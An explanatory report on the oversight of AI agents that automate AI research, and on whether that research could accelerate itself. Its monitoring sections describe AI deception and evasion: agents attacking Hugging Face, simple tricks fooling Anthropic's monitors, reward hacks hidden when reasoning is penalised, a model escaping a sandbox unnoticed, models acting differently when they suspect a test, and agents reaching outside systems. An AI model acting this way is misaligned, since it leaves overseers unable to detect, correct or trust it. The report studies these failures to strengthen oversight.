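Reviewers can't check what the company didn't record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes several such gaps. In the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because some computing environments had reset and some runs had ended early.

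High overall monitoring coverage can hide an important gap. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack. Coverage for agents that can change training code or reach model weights would be a more useful figure.

In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring covered only agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and missed all work by subagents (agents started by another agent). The researcher also found a flaw that could leave an agent's work unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems.

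### How much work people can check

Suppose a company's agents work 50,000 hours a day. That is about what 2,000 researchers would generate at OpenAI's August rate of 3.1 agent-workdays per day of human work. The company has 100 reviewers, who each spend six hours a day reading records. In an hour, a reviewer can check five hours of an agent's work. The share they can check is then:

(100 reviewers × 6 hours × 5 agent-hours per hour) ÷ 50,000 agent-hours = 6 per cent

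Checking all of the agents' work would take about 1,670 reviewers, nearly as many people as the company has researchers. If the agents' hours doubled five times and the review staff stayed the same, the share of work they could check would fall below 0.2 per cent.

The review rate is a guess, and it would vary a lot. A reviewer can check a routine series of tests in seconds, but a subtle change to a training program may take longer to check than to write.

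Reviewing a random 6 per cent of agent sessions is likely to catch common problems but miss rare ones. If 50 sessions a day involve the same kind of misbehaviour, reviewers have about a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. If one agent plants a single backdoor, they have a 6 per cent chance of reading that session, and they might still not notice the backdoor.

Outside investigators face the same problem. METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day visit to OpenAI that ended up taking six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board to analyse, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run.

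Skilled reviewers are also scarce. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether today's safety training will work on stronger models takes expertise comparable to that of senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. A company that assigns these people to review loses some of the research they would otherwise do.

### Using AI to review AI

AI can read far more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which models had attacked real systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work.

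People still have to check what the AI flags. Suppose agents finish 100,000 tasks a day and ten of them involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other tasks leaves people about 1,009 cases to check. At ten minutes each, these would occupy 28 of the 100 reviewers. The company can now check every task at least superficially, although the monitor still misses one serious case a day.

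Anthropic's training monitors reliably detected about 90 per cent of the reward hacks in one test. But Anthropic already knew about those hacks, and the monitors may do worse on unfamiliar ones or against a model that is trying to deceive them. In its March test, METR found that even basic attempts to fool the monitors of Anthropic's internal agents reliably succeeded.

Anthropic's first search for attacks on real systems also relied on AI agents. It missed a set of transcripts from models with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The larger search found all four incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that the larger search can find incidents like those four, but weaker evidence that there are no other kinds of incident.

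Using a second model to check the first doesn't show whether either can be trusted. Models from the same company usually share much of their training, so they may have the same blind spots or even the same harmful goals. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

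If a third model checks the second, people still need a way to check the third. At some point, they have to test the reviewing model on cases to which they already know the answer, and read some of the work it approved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did part of this with a monitor for cheating, comparing its results with examples that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

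### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Monitors catch much more misbehaviour when they can read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. In METR's tests, the average share they caught rose from 52 to 80 per cent. But this advantage depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing.

A company can weaken this link by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

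Suppose the model committed 100 hacks at the start and didn't mention about 11 of them. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, it committed about 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46, roughly four times as many as before. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

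A related technical error at Anthropic caused 8 per cent of training episodes to base part of the reward on what the model wrote in its scratchpad, where it does its reasoning.

Newer models also need to write out less of their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published with it on 2 December, summarises the evidence. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

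AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the released model would escape from a company's systems, but it suggests that watching actions alone is becoming less effective.

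Oversight is also harder because models that suspect they are being tested may behave better than they would in real work. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act differently. Anthropic's audits, which examine a model's internal workings, linked this suspicion to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without this information, it is hard to know how much to discount the model's good test results.

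A model's reasoning can also be readable but misleading. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

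AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. That is somewhat encouraging for AI research, where serious sabotage might take an agent many steps to plan. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

### Authority to stop a run

Detecting a problem helps only if someone can act on it in time. Many monitors read an agent's records after it has finished, when the harm may already have happened. During training, a delay can also let bad behaviour become part of the model.

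The person who receives the warning also needs to know when to stop the work. After the June alert, OpenAI's responders saw no need to stop the test, so better detection alone might not have prevented the July attack. A company could make such decisions easier by deciding in advance what would stop a run, and by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for finishing the run on time.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. It then restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. By 1 October it was able to resume most testing. However, AISI has no product to release, so pausing is probably easier for it than for an AI company.

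### Four minimum safeguards

In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues proposed four safeguards as a bare minimum for companies that automate their research. They say two should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. They define this as the point when giving up its agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

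Anthropic may already have passed that point. A productivity gain of a little over twofold would probably be enough, and the true gain could well be higher than that, even if the fourfold gain in its March poll was too high.

By then, a company's staff should thoroughly understand how its models are trained, tested and judged to be safe. Clymer and colleagues add that staff should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. This safeguard is only partly in place. Anthropic screens its training environments for tasks that might reward seeking power, but it has not measured how well the screening works and failed to catch some problematic environments before training on them.

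The company should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. This too is partly in place. Since the July attack, OpenAI has extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. But METR found that companies differ in how thoroughly they track internal compute use.

The other two safeguards should be ready before agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. One is for companies to quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. Companies already have some legal duties to report, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they do so quickly or completely.

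The last safeguard, and the furthest from being in place, is strong security against theft by states or by the company's own models. In 2026, agents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic reached external systems from tests that were supposed to contain them. No one has shown that AI can yet improve itself in the way that would make this safeguard necessary, but a company that waited for proof would have too little time to prepare.

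### What companies could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a list of questions for companies to answer about the models they use internally. The questions also cover publicly available models if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or writing training data. The table gives an example from each of the four categories.

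| Category | Example of what a company would disclose | Possible reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, for example in cyber offence | Competitors might learn about a new model early |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | It could reveal research methods or attract criticism |
| Safeguards | Which protections are in place, and how staff have tested them | It could expose weaknesses to attackers or to the models themselves |
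| Governance | Which uses are prohibited, and who has access | It could reveal poor internal processes |

The paper proposes that companies address most of these concerns by publishing a summary and giving the details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators. This would protect trade secrets and security details, but a regulator could still find a company's practices inadequate.

Companies that can't answer every question could start with four: how their internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards they have, what worrying behaviour they monitor and how they would respond to it, and how much of the training pipeline experts review. The last answer would be especially informative because if expert review fell from 60 to 10 per cent of changes within a year, it would clearly show outsiders that review was not keeping up with the agents.

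The proposal calls for a report after every significant change in how a company uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days. Reports tied to new releases would miss research that doesn't lead directly to a released model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) suggests adding five indicators of whether models' reasoning remains useful for oversight, including whether outsiders can read the reasoning and how faithfully it reflects what the model is doing. At least one leading company has already disclosed each indicator, so reporting them is feasible.

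Outsiders would find many of these reports hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use a false report against them. But that threat deters companies only if someone can find out that the report was false.

### Access for outside evaluators

Most outside evaluators test a model by sending it questions and reading the answers. Some get deeper access, sometimes including the model's weights and training data. Even a complete copy of the model would not show what the company lets its agents do, or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. To check this, evaluators need access to the company's monitoring systems and sandboxes, records such as agent logs and incident reports, and the staff who run the systems.

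Companies have real security reasons to limit evaluators' access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report supported by Google, lists threats that include model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after an evaluation ends. It describes a stalemate in which companies restrict access because of security concerns, leaving evaluators without the information they need.

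Charnock and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes bringing evaluators into an AI company's offices and giving them access similar to that of the company's own risk-assessment staff. To reduce the risk of leaks, evaluators would work under supervision on company computers and might have to wait before joining a competitor. The United States already bars some senior bank examiners from taking paid work at banks they supervised until a year after they leave their jobs as examiners. Leaks would still be possible, but the company already accepts a similar risk from its employees, who may be free to move directly to a competitor.

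Companies also worry about legal and reputational damage. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. Companies can negotiate how to handle sensitive findings, but they can't expect a guarantee that a useful assessment won't embarrass them. The proposal would let companies redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

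METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March and the second at OpenAI with Redwood Research. At OpenAI, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, so evaluators may have to move staff away from pre-release model testing.

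## Whether automated research would speed itself up

After full automation, AI research would keep accelerating if better AI systems added research capacity faster than new improvements became harder to find. Most estimates from past AI progress suggest that research would accelerate, but they rest on poor data, and a plausible correction for scarce computing power reverses the result. A calculation from September 2026 suggests that AI does not yet help research enough to sustain acceleration, but modest changes to its inputs would reverse that result too.

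### The feedback loop as an equation

Most published models of the feedback loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company can do with a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the company can, for example, train an equally capable model with half the compute. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A grows. E is research labour by people or AI systems. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling E makes progress 2^λ times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E stays fixed, each doubling of A divides A's percentage growth rate by 2^β.

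Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a team improves its software by 10 per cent a month. Once the software is twice as good, the same team will improve it by only 5 per cent a month, and must double in size to get back to 10 per cent. Similarly, steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers.

Full automation changes this because better software also increases the number of researchers. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Doubling A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Researchers usually express the balance between these effects as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues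 at a constant percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

### Two worked examples

For their main example, Chan, Winter and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A makes the growth rate 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as high. The next doubling then takes only 76 per cent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency. Reaching a pace ten times as fast takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

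4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI research would make as much progress in five weeks as it now makes in a year.

If λ is instead 0.80 and β is 1.00, then r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 2^0.20, or about 1.15, times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 | Months needed if λ = 0.80 and β = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
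| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 75 |

Software becomes 512 times as good in both cases, but this takes over six years with the lower r, compared with about three years and four months at today's pace.

Even with r below 1, there could be a large burst of progress. Both examples start at today's pace, but full automation might raise the pace at once by giving the company far more researchers. If the pace tripled at the start and r were 0.8, progress would then slow, but it would take about 20 months to fall back to today's pace, and by then the software would be 243 times as good.

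The 17 months also depends on λ and β separately. The λ in the example is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, although researchers often duplicate each other's work. Because of this duplication, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives 1 as the upper limit of λ in its account of Jones's equation. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, r would be the same as in the example, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

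The timing would also depend on luck. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats the shrinking series of doublings as a random process. If each doubling came from a single idea that could arrive at any moment, with the same average waiting times as before, the total time would still average 17 months, with a standard deviation of about seven months.

### What past AI progress shows about r

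Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing the growth of research effort in each field with the improvement in its software. If research effort doubles and software becomes four times as efficient, r is 2.

The central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 per cent credible interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so the true value has a 90 per cent chance of lying in that range if the model and data are right. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extend below 1, with one running from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71. Taken at face value, the estimates make acceleration more likely than not in all three fields, but they don't rule out a slowdown in computer vision or reinforcement learning.

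These estimates of r may be inaccurate because they measure research labour only within each field. Ho and Whitfill had no direct record of that labour, so they used the number of papers in each field. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the measure as a count of unique authors, but either count misses ideas that come from other fields. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Leaving out neighbouring fields distorts r only if their workforce grew at a different rate. Suppose software became eight times as efficient, which is three doublings, while the counted workforce doubled twice. Then r is three divided by two, or 1.5. If slower-growing fields also contributed, and the whole workforce went through only 1.5 doublings, r is 2.

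The growth of computing power probably biases the estimates upwards. Software and compute improved together, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to software may have been possible only because companies kept adding chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If a company stopped adding chips, the gains that depend on increasing scale might stop too. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need additional chips.

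The estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model, but Ho and Whitfill's data cover the compute needed to train one. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips, and nobody knows how many average researchers one better researcher is worth. The number could be very high, because many mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and better tools, another reason r could be higher than they suggest.

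Ho and Whitfill's second method avoids counting papers. It uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025, when its compute spending rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, and assume that training efficiency tripled each year. This gives

r = ln 3.0 / (0.67 × ln 3.7 + 0.33 × ln 2.3) ≈ 0.95

which is just below the threshold.

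Both methods still have to allow for compute, because an automated company would gain AI researchers much faster than it gained chips for experiments. In a simple model where compute has two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, extra labour alone has only a third of the effect, so the relevant value of r is a third as large, and even 1.9 falls to about 0.6. This correction is probably the strongest reason to doubt that better software alone could cause an explosion. Its size depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. The research organisation Forethought makes a different assumption in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation in which compute stays constant while AI labour grows with software quality.

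### Brakes that the equation leaves out

Amdahl's law also applies to research tasks that only people can do. If people still have to do 5 per cent of the original work, research can become at most 20 times as fast, and if they have to do 1 per cent, at most 100 times. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how quickly the human share shrinks, which Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (July 2026). They find, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks cannot be automated for a time.

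The framework from Cunningham and colleagues adds together several feedback loops. For example, better models help researchers find better algorithms, and they also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Together, the loops can produce an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. The framework shows what could happen under certain conditions, but there is little evidence on whether those conditions hold. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

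AI might also speed up only some kinds of improvement. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Some improvements, such as faster GPU kernels, have a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

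METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents quickly found some cheap ways to speed up the training, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one heavily optimised program, so they may not apply to newer agents or other work. But they fit the pattern in other tests, where agents are good at finding shallow improvements and less good at changing the underlying method.

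Data could also run short. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little new internet text to sustain even today's pace. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers partly makes up for this in mathematics and much of AI research. In biology, the feedback may have to come from laboratory experiments, which are slower and more expensive. AI research could therefore accelerate well before most other fields.

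Cunningham and colleagues point to a disagreement about how much of past software progress came from better data. If most of it did, whether automated research would speed itself up depends partly on the type of data. Filtering web text seems to be a one-time gain, because a company can remove the low-quality text only once. Practice environments for reinforcement learning are more promising, since AI systems can help build new ones.

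Some research takes a long time no matter how many researchers a company has. The ninth doubling in the first worked example takes about two weeks, while training a frontier model can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so companies could keep shortening both. However, if efficiency doubles, a company can train the same model in six weeks instead of twelve, or a better one in twelve, but it can't get the full benefit of both. It could also skip pre-training and keep improving one model through post-training, although nobody knows how much the model could improve that way.

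Adding researchers also stops helping at some point, because some discoveries have to come before others. Jones's equation has no such limit, and predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress within five minutes. Economists have mostly tested it on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, so it may be badly wrong for a workforce that grows a hundredfold. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative model, proposed by the economist Philip Trammell, in which research effort and existing software quality are complements. In this model, a sudden, large increase in researchers achieves little until earlier discoveries have improved the software they build on. This is more realistic, but it makes the strength of the feedback harder to estimate.

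Ord's argument concerns how long each round of improvement takes. If the doubling times in the first worked example kept shrinking forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) months, or just under 19. Software quality would then be infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then. Ord says the problem arises because the equation treats feedback as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to find an improvement and the company has to build it into a new system before the next round can start. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

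If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, and progress can't become infinite no matter how much each round achieves. Suppose each round in the example produces one doubling and no round can take less than a month. The rounds get shorter until the seventh, and after that they all take a month. The pace of progress levels off at 4.5 times today's and never reaches ten times. But software would still become about 4,000 times as good each year, compared with a bit over six times now. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to reject the most extreme forecasts, but only a weak reason to expect a manageable pace.

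Ord thinks one likely course is for progress to accelerate while the generation time falls, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as software approaches some limit. Researchers could not reliably distinguish this course from others using early measurements, because growth that looks explosive at first may later slow, and growth that looks modest may later become explosive. Even growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months would not show that progress was heading towards infinity.

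The choice of measure adds to the difficulty. METR's time horizon could in theory become infinite if a system completed the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, even if it could not learn a new skill from a few examples.

### How close current systems are

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already contributes enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it doesn't require full automation. It happens if this product is greater than 1:

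returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability

The first factor, r, is set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. Capability is measured with Epoch AI's capabilities index. The third factor is set at 6.5, based on the link between training compute and this index, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

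They know least about the second factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity rose fourfold after that, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the March 2026 poll, the gain was about 9 per cent per point. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach the threshold.

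This is weaker evidence against an acceleration than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which a 9 per cent gain would already exceed. Other changes to the assumptions make an acceleration less likely. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's productivity, while research also depends on compute. If labour has a third of the weight, a fourfold gain in labour raises research output by only about 3 per cent per point. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore have grown much faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r.

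The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the earlier ones did. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that the newest systems are likely approaching the threshold. Two of them are more cautious in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), where they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

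### What the workshop experts disagreed about

The experts who met at Georgetown in July 2025 knew most of these arguments and still disagreed. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better in at least some important areas. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. The table lists four of these pictures, with an observation that would count against each.

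| Picture | What happens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of research, and each gain speeds up the next | AI does far more of the work for several model generations, but software improves no faster |
| Fizzle | AI does most of the research, but the gains are too small to compound | Each generation shortens the time to the next without extra compute |
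| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest | AI reliably takes over choosing research programmes and other work now left to people |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do | Research speeds up while people's role shrinks and no new tasks appear |

People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away evidence against their view. In 2025, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. Rapid automation of coding may likewise be a step towards automating everything else, or it may only show that coding is unusually easy to specify and check.

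Evidence about judgement should therefore persuade sceptics more than another high coding score. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This is some evidence that AI systems' research judgement is improving along with their coding. The evidence would be stronger if they also chose successful research programmes that people had not already framed for them, but high-level planning is still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produce.

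The pace of software progress is the most useful evidence on whether an explosion is likely. Companies can measure this by tracking how much compute they need to reach a fixed training loss. If agents did ten times as much work and the compute needed fell no faster than before, that would suggest some other part of research was holding progress back. If companies kept hiring researchers for new kinds of work each time agents took over the old kinds, that would also count against an explosion.

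The participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI research became fully automated. Some thought a system able to do AI research would obviously be good at many other things. Others expected it to need expensive new data for each field, or long periods of trial and error. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking sample efficiency, which is how much a model can learn from little data. If sample efficiency rose as automation increased, abilities would be more likely to spread quickly beyond AI research.

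Forecasts from around the same time leaned towards slower progress without ruling out the alternative. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He was predicting automation, which could happen without progress accelerating.

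Experiments inside companies could narrow the disagreement. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers to estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected almost nothing from extra researchers alone, it would be hard to believe that millions of AI researchers could cause explosive progress on the same chips.

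## How automated research could cause large-scale harm

Automated AI research could cause large-scale harm in three main ways. Dangerous capabilities could arrive before society has defences against them. AI systems could pass faults to their successors while people lose the ability to find those faults. And whoever controls the fastest systems could become too powerful for anyone else to restrain. An intelligence explosion would make each of these worse, but heavy automation could cause some of this harm even if AI progress stayed at today's pace.

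| Danger | Premise it depends on | Heavy automation at today's pace | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities outrun defences | AI speeds up threats more than defences | Serious in some fields, such as software security | Years of preparation time shrink to months |
| Faults pass to successors | Faults build up faster than people find them | Possible over several generations of models | New generations arrive too quickly for people to check each one |
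| Power escapes its usual checks | The leader's advantage is large and lasts long enough to use | Employees lose influence, but rivals stay close | A lead of a few months could become decisive |

### Capabilities that arrive before the defences

If AI research speeds up, models gain dangerous capabilities sooner, and companies and governments have less time to prepare for each one. Eventually someone uses a capability before there is a defence against it, but only if AI speeds up the threat more than the defence.

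Biology is the clearest example. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines faster. But a virus spreads on its own, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

Suppose that, at today's pace, AI will be able to help design a dangerous new virus in three years. To prepare, a country needs six months to develop better vaccine technology and then 18 months to build factories and train staff, so it would be ready with a year to spare. If AI progress doubled in speed, the capability would arrive in 18 months. Even if AI made the development work ten times as fast, the country would still need almost 19 months and would not be ready in time.

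A doubling in the pace of AI progress is plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. The estimate covers one company and relies partly on evidence that outsiders can't see, but if it is roughly right, the time available to prepare is already shrinking.

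Testing could also fall behind. Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published this review almost four months after mid-July. If automation doubled the pace of research, nearly eight months of progress at the old pace could happen in that time.

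Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, describe how AI progress could accelerate uncontrollably without outsiders noticing. A company uses a new model internally to speed up its research, and replaces it as soon as a better one is ready. In their example, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency rises from threefold to ninefold. This doubles the rate of progress, because two threefold gains in a row make a ninefold gain, so a year's progress takes six months. They call it a tripling, which would require a 27-fold gain. If the company released none of these models, governments might learn what the models could do only after something went wrong.

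Even progress in public models might not alarm many people. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball argues that AI already improves too quickly for most people to follow, so they may not notice if the pace increases.

Software should be easier to defend than public health, because AI can speed up both attack and defence, but people still have to install the fixes. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Fixing flaws then replaced finding them as the slow part of the work. This happened with a model from early 2026, without an intelligence explosion.

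Sceptics doubt that AI's abilities will broaden as quickly as the argument suggests. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding more agents.

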